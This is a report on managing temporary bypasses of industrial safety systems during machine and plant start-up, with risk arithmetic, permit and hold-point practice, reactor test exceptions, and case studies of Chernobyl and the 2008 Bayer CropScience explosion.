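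US offshore rules allow similar logic for sensors that shut down equipment when its pressure is too low. Low pressure can mean a leak, but a pump that has just started also has low pressure. Under FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 30. Mineral Resources § 30.250.870*, a timer can end the sensor's bypass, typically within 15 seconds and always within 45, or the bypass can end when the pressure passes the sensor's set point. If there is a leak, the pressure may never reach that point, and the bypass may never end. People must therefore monitor the sensor if its bypass can last longer than 45 seconds. Garcia's drier avoids this problem because its override has a time limit that shuts the process down.

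### Calculating the risk of a bypass

A demand is an event that requires a shutdown function to act, such as pressure rising past its limit. The demand rate is the expected number of demands in a year. The probability of failure on demand is the share of demands on which the function does not work. Together they give the hazard frequency, which is how often a demand gets past the function:

*hazard frequency* = *demand rate* × *probability of failure on demand*

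Suppose, for illustration, that a function faces one demand every five years (0.2 a year) and fails on one demand in 200 (0.005). The hazard frequency is then 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001 a year, or once every 1,000 years.

Now suppose operators bypass the function for 72 hours, which is 0.0082 of a year. The function can't stop any demand that occurs in that time. At the usual demand rate, the probability of at least one is about 0.2 × 0.0082 = 0.0016. The probability of an unstopped demand in a year of normal running is 0.001, so the three-day bypass carries about as much risk as 1.6 years of normal running.

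The demand rate is probably higher than usual during start-up. If it is 20 times the usual rate, or 4 a year, the probability becomes 4 × 0.0082 = 0.033, which is equivalent to 33 years of normal risk.

The plant could give an operator an alarm and a way to stop the process by hand. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an ordinary safety alarm like this as reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. A company that claims a larger reduction must meet the stricter standard for automatic safety systems. A tenfold reduction lowers the probability to 0.0033, or 3.3 years of normal risk.

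| Situation during the 72 hours | Demands a year | Share that get through | Hazard probability | Years of normal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassed, usual demand rate | 0.2 | 1 | 0.0016 | 1.6 |
| Bypassed, start-up demand rate | 4 | 1 | 0.033 | 33 |
| Bypassed, start-up demand rate, with alarm | 4 | 0.1 | 0.0033 | 3.3 |
| Function working, start-up demand rate | 4 | 0.005 | 0.00016 | 0.16 |

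The last row is the fairest comparison, because the plant has to start up either way. With the function working, the start-up would carry as much risk as about two months of normal operation. The alarm is therefore 20 times worse than the function it replaces, and a regulator that insists on equal protection should not accept the alarm alone.

In practice, the alarm may reduce risk by less than tenfold. Tenfold is the most that HSE normally allows, and the operator has other work to do. Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations* notes that operators and procedures are often already the key layer of protection during these operations. If the applicant assumed a careful operator when estimating the demand rate, also counting that operator's response to the alarm would make the risk look too low.

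When a plant keeps running while someone repairs a faulty shutdown function with no backup, the first edition of the international standard for these systems (IEC, 2003) requires temporary measures that reduce risk at least as much as the working function did. The second edition's wording on bypasses leaves more room for argument, because it requires only "adequate risk reduction", according to Elliott in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, a paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric.

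Shortening the bypass greatly reduces the risk. If the function is out for one hour instead of 72, with the alarm in place for that hour, the whole start-up carries about as much risk as 0.2 years of normal operation. That is close to the figure for a start-up with no bypass, and it is the main numerical argument for start-up logic that restores protection within minutes. This estimate assumes that demands are spread evenly over the three days. If most of them come in the hour when the function is off, shortening the bypass reduces risk much less.

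The applicant should take the demand rate from the shutdown system's design record rather than guess it at the last minute. Under IEC's standard, the system's designers must record what they expect to cause demands and how often, and must identify abnormal modes of operation, such as start-up. If the record gives a rate only for steady running, the applicant should ask how that rate would change during start-up before using it.

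### How averaging hides the risk

The start-up with the alarm can look serious or trivial depending on the averaging period, although the danger during the 72 hours is the same. During those hours, the hazard frequency is equivalent to 0.4 a year, or 400 times the normal figure. Averaged over the whole year, it is about four times normal. If the plant starts up once every five years and the applicant averages over all five, it is less than twice normal.

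An average also hides who bears the risk. A permanent employee might be near the plant for all five years, but a commissioning engineer may be there only for the start-up. If she starts ten such plants in a year, she is exposed to 33 years' worth of normal risk.

ONR's draft rules out relying solely on averages or other numerical estimates. A company cannot use the short duration of a risk as its only argument, although duration can be part of a broader case. It also should not focus on doing a risky activity less often simply to improve the annual figure.

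An applicant should therefore report the hazard frequency during the bypass as well as the total for the whole start-up. The total is useful for comparing a one-hour bypass with a 72-hour one, but the frequency is more useful for deciding who should be on site during the bypass.

### When nobody knows the demand rate

The twentyfold increase strongly affects the result, and for a new type of plant it may be little more than a guess. The 72-hour bypass without an alarm would carry about 8 years of normal risk if the true increase were fivefold, and roughly 150 years if it were a hundredfold. An applicant who cannot narrow that range should present the whole range.

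A wider range would still not cover hazards that nobody has thought of. In June 2013 operators at the Williams Olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, suspected that a heat exchanger was fouled and began to bring its spare into use. They let hot water into one side of the spare while the valves on the other side were still shut. Hydrocarbons trapped in the closed side vaporised and burst the spare. The explosion and fire killed two people and injured 167.

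The company had added the shut-off valves years before, and its review of that change missed the danger. According to EPA, the company's wider hazard studies either missed it too or called for protection that nobody finished installing. Any calculation that relied on a study that missed the danger would have left out this accident.

The first revision of NRC's *RG 1.177*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimates the risk of taking reactor equipment out of service in much the same way as the example above. It subtracts the normal risk rate from the rate without the equipment, then multiplies by the duration. But the NRC does not accept a request to change a plant's operating limits on such results alone. It also expects several independent layers of protection, partly because some failures are unknown and no analysis includes them. (AI evaluators who switch off a new model's filters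 have the same problem, with less history to draw on.)

If the applicant cannot justify an estimate of how likely harm is, the case for the exemption has to depend more on limiting the harm that could occur. NRC's *Westinghouse STS*, a set of model operating limits for one family of US reactors, contains a ready-made exemption of this kind for physics tests, which measure how a reactor's core behaves. These tests can require control-rod positions that the normal limits forbid, so operators may suspend five named limits during them.

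In return, operators must keep the reactor below 5% of full power. They test the instruments that measure power before they begin, then check the power and coolant temperature, typically every 30 minutes. If the power exceeds the limit, they must shut the reactor down immediately. All other operating limits stay in force unless the exemption specifically changes them. Because a reactor's power can rise very quickly, the exemption depends on working instruments and a shutdown system that is ready to use, as well as on low power.

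## Protecting people while normal safeguards are missing

The fitters on the stamping line have to work near the press before its fence and light curtain are ready, so they need other protection until then. A compensating measure is a temporary protection that replaces a missing or bypassed safeguard.

Some compensating measures are much better than others. HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, a guide for offshore inspectors, ranks the options for designing a plant. Avoiding a hazard comes first, then replacing it with something less dangerous or reducing it, then technical controls, and finally procedures. Measures that protect a whole group rank above those that protect one person. The same ranking makes sense for a test. For example, running a press slowly is better than telling the fitters to be careful.

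### Before the machine first moves

DGUV's guidance on trial operation also shows what has to come first. It is based on accident findings and a specialist committee's knowledge, but it doesn't include figures for how much each measure reduces risk.

The first step is to appoint the trial leader, because someone has to choose the other measures and check that they work. A long trial also needs a deputy. DGUV expects the leader to plan the order of work, assess the hazards, decide who may operate the controls, and check the workers' qualifications, including their language skills.

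The leader then marks the danger zones, allowing for faults as well as intended operation. If a tool could break and fly out of the press, the danger zone is larger than the area the press can reach.

Before the first run, the crew check that the machine is stable, its power connections are sound and nobody can get an electric shock from it. The emergency stops must already work, because several later measures depend on someone being able to stop the machine at once.

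The crew should cover any safeguard that does not work yet, or mark it "out of service". A dead emergency stop button on a press is arguably worse than no button, because someone may run to it while the press keeps moving.

The crew also test how each drive responds to its controls before any run with dangerous movements. If an electrician has wired the conveyor motor backwards, the crew can find out while the motor is running on its own, rather than when the belt unexpectedly moves towards a fitter.

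### Who may go near a running machine

During the trial, the whole area around the line is closed to unauthorised people. Others may enter only when the line is stopped and the person responsible for that area has agreed. Signs at each entrance give that person's name and telephone number.

The type of barrier depends on who else is on site. Markings or a flexible fence are enough if only the instructed trial crew can enter the area. If other contractors or the customer's staff are nearby, DGUV calls for solid mesh fences and interlocked doors, since these people may not know what the markings mean.

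Nobody should start a dangerous movement just because an agreed time has arrived. If a fitter promises to be clear of the press by 10:15 and the job overruns, a colleague who relies on the clock will start the press with the fitter still inside. Parvin's injury in the 1952 case came from a similar failure.

The crew may run unguarded parts only if they can see every dangerous movement, using mirrors or cameras where necessary. DGUV notes that new plastic screens often arrive with a protective film that people can't see through, and that installers tend to leave it on until the machine goes into service. The crew should remove the film before the trial.

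Some work, such as watching where a part jams, has to be done while the machine is moving. DGUV's example speed limits for this work are 250 millimetres per second where moving parts cannot crush or shear anyone, and 33 where they can. If a person takes half a second to react, a part travels 125 millimetres at the higher speed and about 17 at the lower. Even the shorter distance is enough to trap a finger, so the crew need other protection as well.

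They should therefore also use a hold-to-run control, which moves the machine only while someone is holding it. On a handheld unit, DGUV combines this with an emergency stop and an enabling switch, which the operator must also hold before the machine can move. For especially risky work, another person can stand outside the danger zone with their own enabling switch and emergency stop.

Slow running cannot show how the line behaves at production speed, so the crew also have to test it at that speed. During those tests, low speed no longer protects them, and they have to rely on where they stand. Observers stand in protected places inside the restricted area. DGUV also recommends a hold-to-run control fixed in place where the machine can't reach the person holding it.

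### Running a machine with a guard removed

DGUV advises manufacturers to consider special operating modes that would let them carry out a trial without bypassing safeguards. European machinery law sets requirements for such modes on machines that need to run with a guard removed or a protective device disabled for certain operations, such as setting up a tool. The operator chooses the mode with a selector, typically a switch that locks in each position.

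Under the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), the selector must meet four conditions at the same time:

| Condition | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| It disables all other control and operating modes | The automatic programme, or a colleague at another panel, starts the machine while someone is working on it |
| Dangerous functions work only while someone keeps operating a control | The machine keeps moving after the operator lets go or falls |
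| Dangerous functions work only in reduced-risk conditions, without hazards from linked sequences | A part moves too fast to avoid, or one movement automatically sets off the next |
| Nobody can set off a dangerous function by acting on a sensor, deliberately or by accident | A hand passes in front of a sensor, and the controls respond as if a new workpiece had arrived |

On the stamping line, a robot loads the press when a sensor detects a sheet of metal. A fitter who reaches in to adjust the sensor could trigger the robot without touching any control. The fourth condition prevents this, and the third stops the robot from moving just because the press has finished its stroke.

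The conditions protect the person holding the control more than they protect anyone else. That person can still start the press without noticing that a second fitter has a hand in it. The low speed gives the second fitter a chance to pull away, but the crew still need rules about who may be inside.

If a machine cannot meet all four conditions at once, the selector must activate other protective measures that create a safe area for the work. The operator must also be able to control the parts they are working on from the place where they adjust them. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation keeps the four conditions.

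The contractor has to build the selector anyway, so it makes sense to finish it early enough for the fitters to use, even if the stamping line does not have to comply until handover.

### Bypass permits in process plants

An operator can't run a refinery with a hold-to-run control, so when a shutdown function is unavailable, the plant usually has to rely on its remaining protections and on people watching the process. A bypass permit records which function is unavailable, why, what will replace it and who agreed to the bypass.

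Deshpande's *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* describes how Total's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, revised its permits. Many sites' bypass procedures fall short of the IEC standard for shutdown systems because they omit some basic information. Operators need to know what accident the bypassed function prevents, how severe that accident could be, which other protections remain and what to do during the bypass.

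In one example, a petrol tank overflows because somebody has sent petrol to the wrong tank. The resulting fire could kill a worker. The tank has a high-level alarm, which alerts an operator to stop the flow, and a separate function that closes the filling valve automatically.

If the automatic function seems to be faulty, the operator must first check that the tank isn't too full. Once the function is bypassed, the operator confirms that the petrol is going to the right tank and that the tank has room for the whole batch. During filling, the operator watches the level and compares its rise with the flow. In a tank with a floor area of 500 square metres, for example, a flow of 250 cubic metres an hour should raise the level by half a metre an hour. If the gauge shows a smaller rise, either the gauge is wrong or some petrol is going elsewhere. The operator must also stop filling if a level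 instrument reports a fault.

These checks are sensible, but most of them depend on one operator, who may be the person who chose the wrong tank. The alarm also needs an operator to respond, so counting each check as a separate layer of protection would be a mistake. Having a second person confirm the choice of tank would probably add more protection than another check by the same operator.

A plant should also bypass as few safeguards as possible at once. If the tank's alarm is out of action too, nothing will alert an operator who has stopped watching the gauge. The refinery's database lists the other protections for each function, so operators can check that these work before starting the bypass. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, from AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety, recommends installing spare devices so that technicians can repair one without disabling the whole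 function.

Everyone on shift has to know about the bypass. Port Arthur's old procedure used paper forms, and the control-room operator, the shift supervisor and the outside operator could each have a copy showing a different status. The refinery replaced these with an electronic form, which staff complete and keep posted at the control console until the bypass ends. They also record the bypass in the shift reports and tell the next shift about it. CCPS adds that plants should use locks or passwords to control who can start a bypass.

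Approval also has to be renewed. Port Arthur's form has spaces for five renewals, each with the names of the equipment's owner, a control-room operator and a supervisor. A bypass still needed after 60 hours, or five shifts, requires further authorisation. But a shift supervisor can sign both the original permit and this extension, so the extension might not be reviewed by anyone more senior.

A time limit alone does not protect people if conditions in the plant change before the permit expires. If a supervisor approves a bypass at 8:00 while the tank is idle, the permit may still be valid when a delivery starts at 14:00 and the risk is quite different. CCPS therefore advises plants to re-evaluate long permits to check that conditions have not changed significantly and that the compensating measures still work. ConocoPhillips' *Life Saving Rules Standard* (2025) instructs the oil company's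 workers to stop when conditions change, reassess the hazards, revise the permit if necessary and confirm the protective measures again.

The refinery bans bypasses when the process is upset and nobody knows why. But if a function has already tripped and is blocking a start-up, operators can override it without completing the risk assessment form, because the start-up procedure should already contain the necessary controls. They must remove the override as soon as the readings are stable. Skipping the form is reasonable for a start-up that the plant has performed many times, but the team should complete it before a first start.

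### Reactor tests with substitute limits

The NRC's physics tests exception suspends certain limits and substitutes a few simpler ones. The exception is optional under the NRC's *LCO Applicability*, the rules for applying its model operating limits, so a crew that can run a test within the normal limits may do so.

Three of the five suspended limits govern the positions of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the chain reaction. For example, each rod must normally stay within 12 steps of its group's intended position, which would prevent a test that moves one rod on its own. The fourth limit governs how the chain reaction responds as the coolant warms, and the fifth sets the lowest coolant temperature at which the reactor may sustain a chain reaction. The crew may also run the reactor with only three working channels on some of the instruments that can automatically shut it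 down.

In return, the crew must keep three quantities within limits:

| Quantity | Limit | Typical check | If the reactor is outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Below 5% of full power | Every 30 minutes | Open the trip breakers immediately, which drops the rods into the core |
| Coolant temperature | At least 531°F (277°C) in the coolest loop | Every 30 minutes | Correct it within 15 minutes, or shut down within another 15 |
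| Shutdown margin | The limit set for that core | Every 24 hours | Start adding boron within 15 minutes and end the exception within an hour |

The temperature is a typical value, and each plant sets its own. NRC's *PHYSICS TESTS Exceptions-MODE 2*, one plant's version, uses 530°F and the same 5% power limit.

Shutdown margin is how far the reactor would fall below a self-sustaining chain reaction if the rods dropped in. A rod that is already in the core can't slow the reaction any further, so the normal limits on inserting rods help to preserve this margin. The test suspends those limits, so the crew have to check the margin directly. If it is too small, they add boron to the coolant to absorb neutrons.

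The exception also specifies in advance what the crew will do if something goes wrong, so nobody has to decide during the test whether 6% power is close enough to the 5% limit.

### Hold points as power rises

A reactor that runs well at 5% power may not run well at 100%. A hold point is a stage where testing must stop until a named person has reviewed the results and approved the next stage. For the stamping line, the move from slow running to production speed would be a natural hold point.

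Some of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's model limits restrict a reactor's power until the crew have completed certain checks. After refuelling, the crew may not go above 5% power until they have shown that the core's reactivity is close to its predicted value. They may not go above 75% until they have measured how power is distributed through the core, because one part of the fuel can overheat even when the total power is acceptable.

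If the highest local heat output is 4% over its limit, the crew must reduce power by at least 4% of full power within 15 minutes, then measure again before raising it. A related limit covers how much the coolant heats up in the hottest channel. If that limit is exceeded, the crew repeats the measurements before the reactor passes 50% power, before it passes 75%, and within 24 hours of reaching 95%.

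A hold point is not much use if the team decides what counts as a good result after seeing it, particularly when the project is late. NRC's *AP1000 Startup Test Inspections*, which covers a newer reactor design, tells inspectors to watch start-up tests and check whether the company evaluates the results against its acceptance criteria.

### The Chernobyl test

Early on 26 April 1986, a test at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine ended with its fourth reactor destroyed. The test was meant to show whether a turbine slowing down after a power failure could still generate enough electricity to run the cooling pumps.

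*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, corrected their 1986 account, which had relied on Soviet experts who mainly blamed the operators. It also reprinted the findings of a later Soviet commission, which said that this test should have been part of the checks before commercial operation, but that the plant commissioned the reactor in December 1983 without it. Earlier attempts at the plant, beginning in 1982, had been inconclusive.

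The delay probably made the test more dangerous. With fresh fuel, extra steam in the core would have slightly slowed the chain reaction. By 1986 the fuel was partly used and the designers had allowed operators to remove most of the extra neutron absorbers, so extra steam sped up the reaction.

The planners treated the test as purely electrical. The commission considered this wrong because the test changed the power supply to essential systems and interfered with the reactor's protections. It thought the reactor's designers, its scientific manager and the regulator should all have approved the test, but the rules at the time did not require the plant to ask them. The commission did not object to the basic idea of the test, but the planners did not know how the reactor would behave under the conditions they had chosen.

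The staff had disabled or altered several protections:

- **Emergency core cooling.** They disconnected this system at 14:00 on 25 April. The test procedure called for it, and the chief engineer had authorised it.
- **The shutdown signal for the loss of both turbines.** They blocked it at 00:43 on 26 April, as the operating procedures allowed at low power.
- **The low-water shutdown in the steam drums.** They did not switch it to the stricter setting that the procedures required. A less strict setting still worked.

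The IAEA's advisers concluded that disconnecting the cooling system did not affect the accident. They also withdrew their earlier claim that the turbine signal would have saved the reactor, because the signal might instead have destroyed it sooner.

Investigators still criticised how casually the Chernobyl plant treated its protections. Just as the staff disconnected the emergency cooling, the controller of the Kiev power grid asked them to postpone the test. The reactor then ran at half power for about 11 hours without the system. The bypass was not needed during the delay, and a permit that required fresh approval whenever conditions changed would have given someone a reason to reconnect the cooling.

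The staff planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat. At 00:28, while an operator was switching between power controls, output fell to about 30 megawatts, for reasons that investigators never fully established. The staff could only raise it back to 200. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, and they had to withdraw more control rods to compensate. They then changed the test conditions on the spot and continued. No rule prohibited running the reactor at 200 megawatts, although the IAEA's advisers thought one should have.

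The operating procedures required an immediate shutdown if the equivalent of 15 or fewer control rods remained in the core. Just before the test, the figure was 8. The operators probably did not know this, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. They also thought the minimum was for keeping the power evenly distributed. Nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

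The test began at 01:23:04. Thirty-six seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the commission could not establish why. Each control rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing part. As the rods started down from their highest position, the graphite pushed neutron-absorbing water out of the lower core, which sped up the reaction there. The rods would have needed 18 seconds to go all the way in. Three seconds after the operator pressed the button, power had passed 530 megawatts, and six seconds later an alarm signalled that a fuel channel had burst.

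The IAEA's advisers could not be certain what started the power surge, but they thought the rods were probably decisive. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the flaw in the rods in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but never made them.

The American exception would have required the Chernobyl staff to check that they could shut the reactor down, and to stop if they could not. But its limit on power would have been wrong for this reactor. Two hundred megawatts was only about 6% of full power, and low power turned out to be the most dangerous state for this design. The test needed a minimum power as well as a maximum. The commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 megawatts, but nobody had done the calculations to confirm it.

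The staff had left the emergency shutdown button connected, but an ordinary check of the button would probably not have revealed the problem, because the rods added power only when they started from certain positions in a core with an unusual distribution of power. Before a test, someone who understands the design therefore has to work out whether the remaining safeguards will still work in the state the test will create.

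## Ending the exemption before normal operation begins

After the fitters have measured the stamping press's stopping time, someone has to make sure its light curtain is in place and working before the customer's staff start making parts.

### Setting the end in advance

Whoever grants an exemption should decide when it will end before the test begins, because people come to rely on an exemption once they have it. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a US rule, requires companies to consider, before they change a dangerous chemical process, how long the change needs to last. According to guidance attached to the rule, temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and may become permanent unless someone sets a time limit and monitors it.

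The limit can be a date, an amount of running time or a number of runs. US rules in the eCFR limit running time for boilers and industrial furnaces preparing for a trial burn, a formal test with hazardous waste. Before that test, a company may burn waste only for as long as it needs to get the equipment ready, up to 720 hours of operation. The regulator can extend this once, by up to another 720 hours, if the company shows good cause. A US air-pollution rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, exempts research and demonstration burners for one year after they first burn hazardous waste, and a company that wants longer has to justify it in writing.

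Running time is usually a better measure of people's exposure to danger than calendar time. But a furnace that runs six hours a day would take 120 days to reach a 720-hour limit, and one that rarely runs could stay exempt for years. A fixed end date prevents this, but if the equipment breaks down, the crew may rush the last tests to meet it. An exemption can combine both limits. For example, it might allow fitters 20 strokes of a press, all by Friday evening.

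### When the work is unfinished

If the fitters have not finished by Friday evening, they should stop the press and leave it locked off. Stopping is harder in a chemical plant, where a shutdown is itself risky. The test plan should therefore explain how to stop safely, and the crew should apply for any renewal early enough to stop in time if it is refused.

Renewing an exemption should require new reasons, because the original ones may no longer apply after the test. The need to measure the stopping time justified the first 20 strokes, but it can't justify 20 more if the fitters now have the figure. If they don't have it, the approver should ask what went wrong and why the next 20 strokes would go better. The approver should also ask what has changed since the first approval. AISI failed to do this when it relied on a judgement about earlier AI models.

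Renewals also hide how much risk has built up. In the earlier shutdown function example, a 72-hour bypass at the usual demand rate carried about as much risk as 1.6 years of normal operation. Nine renewals would bring the total to about 16 years, but each form would still show 1.6. The form should therefore give the total bypass time so far as well as the extra time requested.

Allowing only one extension, as the trial-burn rule does, gives a company a strong reason to finish. It also gives the company a reason to declare unfinished equipment ready, so someone has to check whether the equipment is ready.

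### Removing and testing each bypass

A bypass permit covers one bypass, but a large start-up may involve dozens, made by several companies. A register should list them all, with the reason for each, the person responsible and the date it must end. The crew should later add who removed each bypass and who then tested the function.

The register should list functions, not just devices. A single pressure sensor on an offshore platform may perform two functions, triggering a shutdown when pressure is too high and when it is too low. To start a pump, operators may need to bypass only the low-pressure function. In a safety alert, the US offshore regulator, BSEE (2025), described operators using a "maintenance bypass" for this because the same setting also works for repairs and tests. That setting disables both functions and also stops the sensor from triggering a shutdown if it fails or loses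 power. The next shift could not tell from an entry reading "pressure sensor bypassed" that the plant had also lost its protection against high pressure.

After a technician removes a bypass, someone should test the function by simulating a reading beyond the limit and checking that the equipment responds, because the technician may have restored the wrong limit or left a valve shut. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* similarly recommends that the company inspect and test a modification to show that it does what the designers intended.

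### The pre-startup safety review and handover

In a pre-startup safety review, a company checks that a plant is ready to run before introducing hazardous material or energy, and documents the result. The US process safety rule requires one for new plants and for significant modifications. It covers processes with more than a set quantity of certain toxic or reactive chemicals, and most processes with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid or gas. Before any of the dangerous chemicals go in, the company must confirm four things:

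- The construction and equipment match the design.
- Adequate procedures for safety, operation, maintenance and emergencies are in place.
- A new plant has had a hazard analysis and the company has dealt with its recommendations, or a modified plant has met the rule's requirements for managing changes.
- Everyone who will operate the process has finished their training.

The review takes place before the first start, so it can't confirm that the crew has removed the overrides used during that start. The company needs another check once the plant is running steadily. HSE lists a safety audit after a few months of operation, which may catch a forgotten bypass but is much too late to be the first check after startup.

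That second check can be part of a signed handover. The person who led the test signs to confirm that the crew has removed and tested every bypass in the register, or lists any that remain, with a name and a date for each. The person taking over should check some of the entries on the control system before signing, because the contractors who made the bypasses may be gone by the following week.

### The explosion at Bayer CropScience

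In August 2008, Bayer CropScience was restarting a unit that made the insecticide methomyl at its plant in Institute, West Virginia. During a long shutdown, the company had installed a new computer control system and replaced a corroded 25-year-old pressure vessel called the residue treater. *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (CSB, 2011) shows how nearly every step in closing out a project can fail at once.

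The residue treater destroyed leftover methomyl in waste solvent so the plant could burn the solvent as fuel. Operators were supposed to fill the vessel partly with clean solvent, circulate it and heat it to 135°C before adding any waste. Methomyl broke down quickly at that temperature, so it never built up. The reaction released heat and gas, so a large amount breaking down at once could burst the vessel. Interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the solvent was hot enough and circulating.

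The unit was not ready to restart. Operators discovered during the start-up that one valve was missing and another was broken. Engineers had not checked all the new controls. Some measurements appeared in unfamiliar units, and the operators had received little training on the new system for this process. They were working from an unapproved draft procedure more than 1,000 pages long.

Bayer's pre-startup safety review should have caught many of these problems. The reviewers used an eight-page checklist of yes-or-no questions and did not directly involve the operators. They answered "yes" when asked whether the procedures covered the changes, although nobody had updated the procedures for the new control system. They also reported that the start-up would not have enough technical support and named two people to deal with that, but they set no due date, and the start-up went ahead.

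According to the CSB's report, managers had set no deadline, but stocks of methomyl were running low and demand was high for Larvin, the insecticide the plant made from it. In a statement, the CSB (2011) more bluntly attributed the premature start to pressure to resume production. The crew also needed the residue treater running soon because they were running out of solvent, and the treater was the last step in recovering it.

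Staff skipped the solvent-only run, which would have filled and heated the vessel and probably revealed that a steam valve to its heater was closed. They couldn't tell the CSB who had decided to skip it. The operators had bypassed the temperature interlock. A contractor had bypassed the circulation interlock while installing the control system, and nobody had restored it.

At about 4:00 on 28 August, an operator opened the feed valve and waste began to flow into the nearly empty vessel. The waste contained up to 40% methomyl instead of the usual 22%, because the solvent mixture was wrong and the methomyl had stayed dissolved. The crew believed the waste contained little or no methomyl because they had found no methomyl crystals further up the line. Laboratory results from earlier samples showed that something was wrong, but the crew had not reviewed them. At 6:00 the night shift went home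 without telling the day shift that the vessel was filling.

That evening an operator started the circulation pump. The liquid was at 60 to 65°C, less than half the required temperature, and it soon began to warm. The operator thought the heater was working, but the heat was coming from the reaction. At about 22:25 a high-pressure alarm sounded. The operator suspected a blocked vent, a common fault on the old vessel, and sent two colleagues to look.

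The vessel exploded at 22:33. One of the two men died at the scene and the other died 41 days later. Six volunteer firefighters and two railway contractors needed treatment for possible chemical exposure. Officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors for over three hours.

A tank about 70 feet from the vessel held some 13,700 pounds of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. A steel shield protected the tank from debris, but the CSB calculated that the vessel might have caused a release if it had flown toward the tank and struck near the top of the shield's frame.

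### How the workaround became normal

The bypass began because a heater was too weak. The original design set a minimum temperature of 85°C, which was too low for the vessel to destroy enough methomyl. After further studies, engineers raised the minimum to 135°C and added a heater. Several operators told the CSB that the heater could reach only about 130°C.

Some operators therefore bypassed the temperature interlock when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees too cool, and opened the feed valve by hand. The reaction supplied the remaining heat. This worked because the vessel already held plenty of hot solvent and only a little methomyl. Each successful start made the bypass seem more ordinary.

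Others at the plant had chances to stop it. After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators recommended revising the procedures for bypassing interlocks, including temporary bypasses during start-up. In 2005 Bayer's hazard analysts noticed that operators could make unauthorised changes to the old control system, but they recommended no tighter control and assumed that the interlocks would always be on. The new system required a password to bypass a safety interlock, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in during start-ups so that operators could bypass troublesome safeguards.

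The CSB's accounts differ on how much managers knew. Its chairman told Congress that the practice was "longstanding and was known to Bayer managers and engineers" (CSB, 2009) and that managers had long known about the heater. Its investigations manager also said in 2011 that managers knew about the bypassing. But the final report, published the same day, found that management was too far removed from the process to know. The CSB may have meant different levels of management, but it did not explain the difference.

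By 2008 operators could bypass the interlock without giving a reason or an end date, so nothing prompted anyone to ask whether the bypass was still needed. Operators had begun using it when a vessel full of hot solvent was a few degrees too cold. On 28 August the same bypass let them proceed with a vessel that was nearly empty and about 70 degrees too cold.

### How common bypassing is

The best-known figures come from *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a German study carried out for HVBG, a predecessor of DGUV. The study found no reliable earlier estimates, and it is often cited for the claim that about 37% of safeguards are bypassed.

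*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), by members of the same team, explains the method, a two-page questionnaire given mainly to safety inspectors and engineers at training centres. On average, the 940 people who returned it estimated that 14% of protective devices were permanently bypassed and 23% temporarily, a total of 37%. In a second survey, inspectors described 202 actual cases in detail.

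The 37% is therefore an average of expert estimates about metalworking companies, and nobody counted the devices. Some of the experts may have remembered bad workplaces more vividly than good ones. Accounts also disagree about whether the figure refers to devices or machines, and the announcement published by DGUV applies it to machines. The two percentages can differ greatly. If a factory has ten machines with five safeguards each, and workers bypass one safeguard on each of four machines, they have affected 40% of the machines but only 8% of the safeguards.

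DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey specifically about machines. Between 2020 and 2022, 839 people responded, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that safeguards were bypassed on 27.2% of machines, 10% permanently and 17.2% temporarily.

This does not show that bypassing has fallen since 2006. The newer survey covered many more industries, and its organisers recruited respondents through trade fairs, magazines and social media. In wood and metalworking companies, the estimate was 39.6% of machines. More than half of all respondents believed that bypassing had declined over the previous ten years, but that is also an impression.

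In the newer survey, about one in five respondents (21.3%) had seen a manufacturer's staff bypass safeguards while commissioning or servicing a machine. They most often mentioned installation, test operation and first commissioning. Several reported that the fitters had explained how to do it, or that the machine had arrived with a substitute part for defeating a safety switch. If a fitter leaves such a part in the control cabinet, the customer's workers can use it after handover. DGUV worries that the workers may take such behaviour as encouragement, which seems likely.

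About half of the respondents (50.7%) said that a superior had known about a bypass in a company where they worked or advised. Where managers tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Respondents from companies that tolerated it were also about twice as likely to report that it had caused an accident (36.8% against 17.9%). Tolerance may well encourage bypassing, but the same people reported on both, and both were more common in small companies.

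EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) cites this survey for a figure of about 10,000 injuries a year from bypassed safeguards. The survey covered only whether an accident had ever happened, so its answers alone are not enough to calculate an annual total.

### Whether better design would stop it

Many safety specialists reply that workers bypass safeguards because designers leave them little choice. Lüken and colleagues found that some machines could not be used in certain modes without a bypass. When they asked which tasks required a bypass, 423 respondents chose fixing machine faults, 372 chose setting up and 169 chose commissioning. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) likewise traces much of the problem to machines that offer no safe way to do these jobs. In Britain, researchers from the Health and Safety Laboratory identified poor machine design as a major reason operators defeat the interlocks on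 computer-controlled machine tools, according to *Report why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*.

The special operating modes described earlier give workers less reason to bypass safeguards. A fitter who can open the guard and move the press slowly with a hold-to-run control saves very little by taping down the door switch. In Bayer's case, a stronger heater would likewise have removed the operators' reason for bypassing the interlock.

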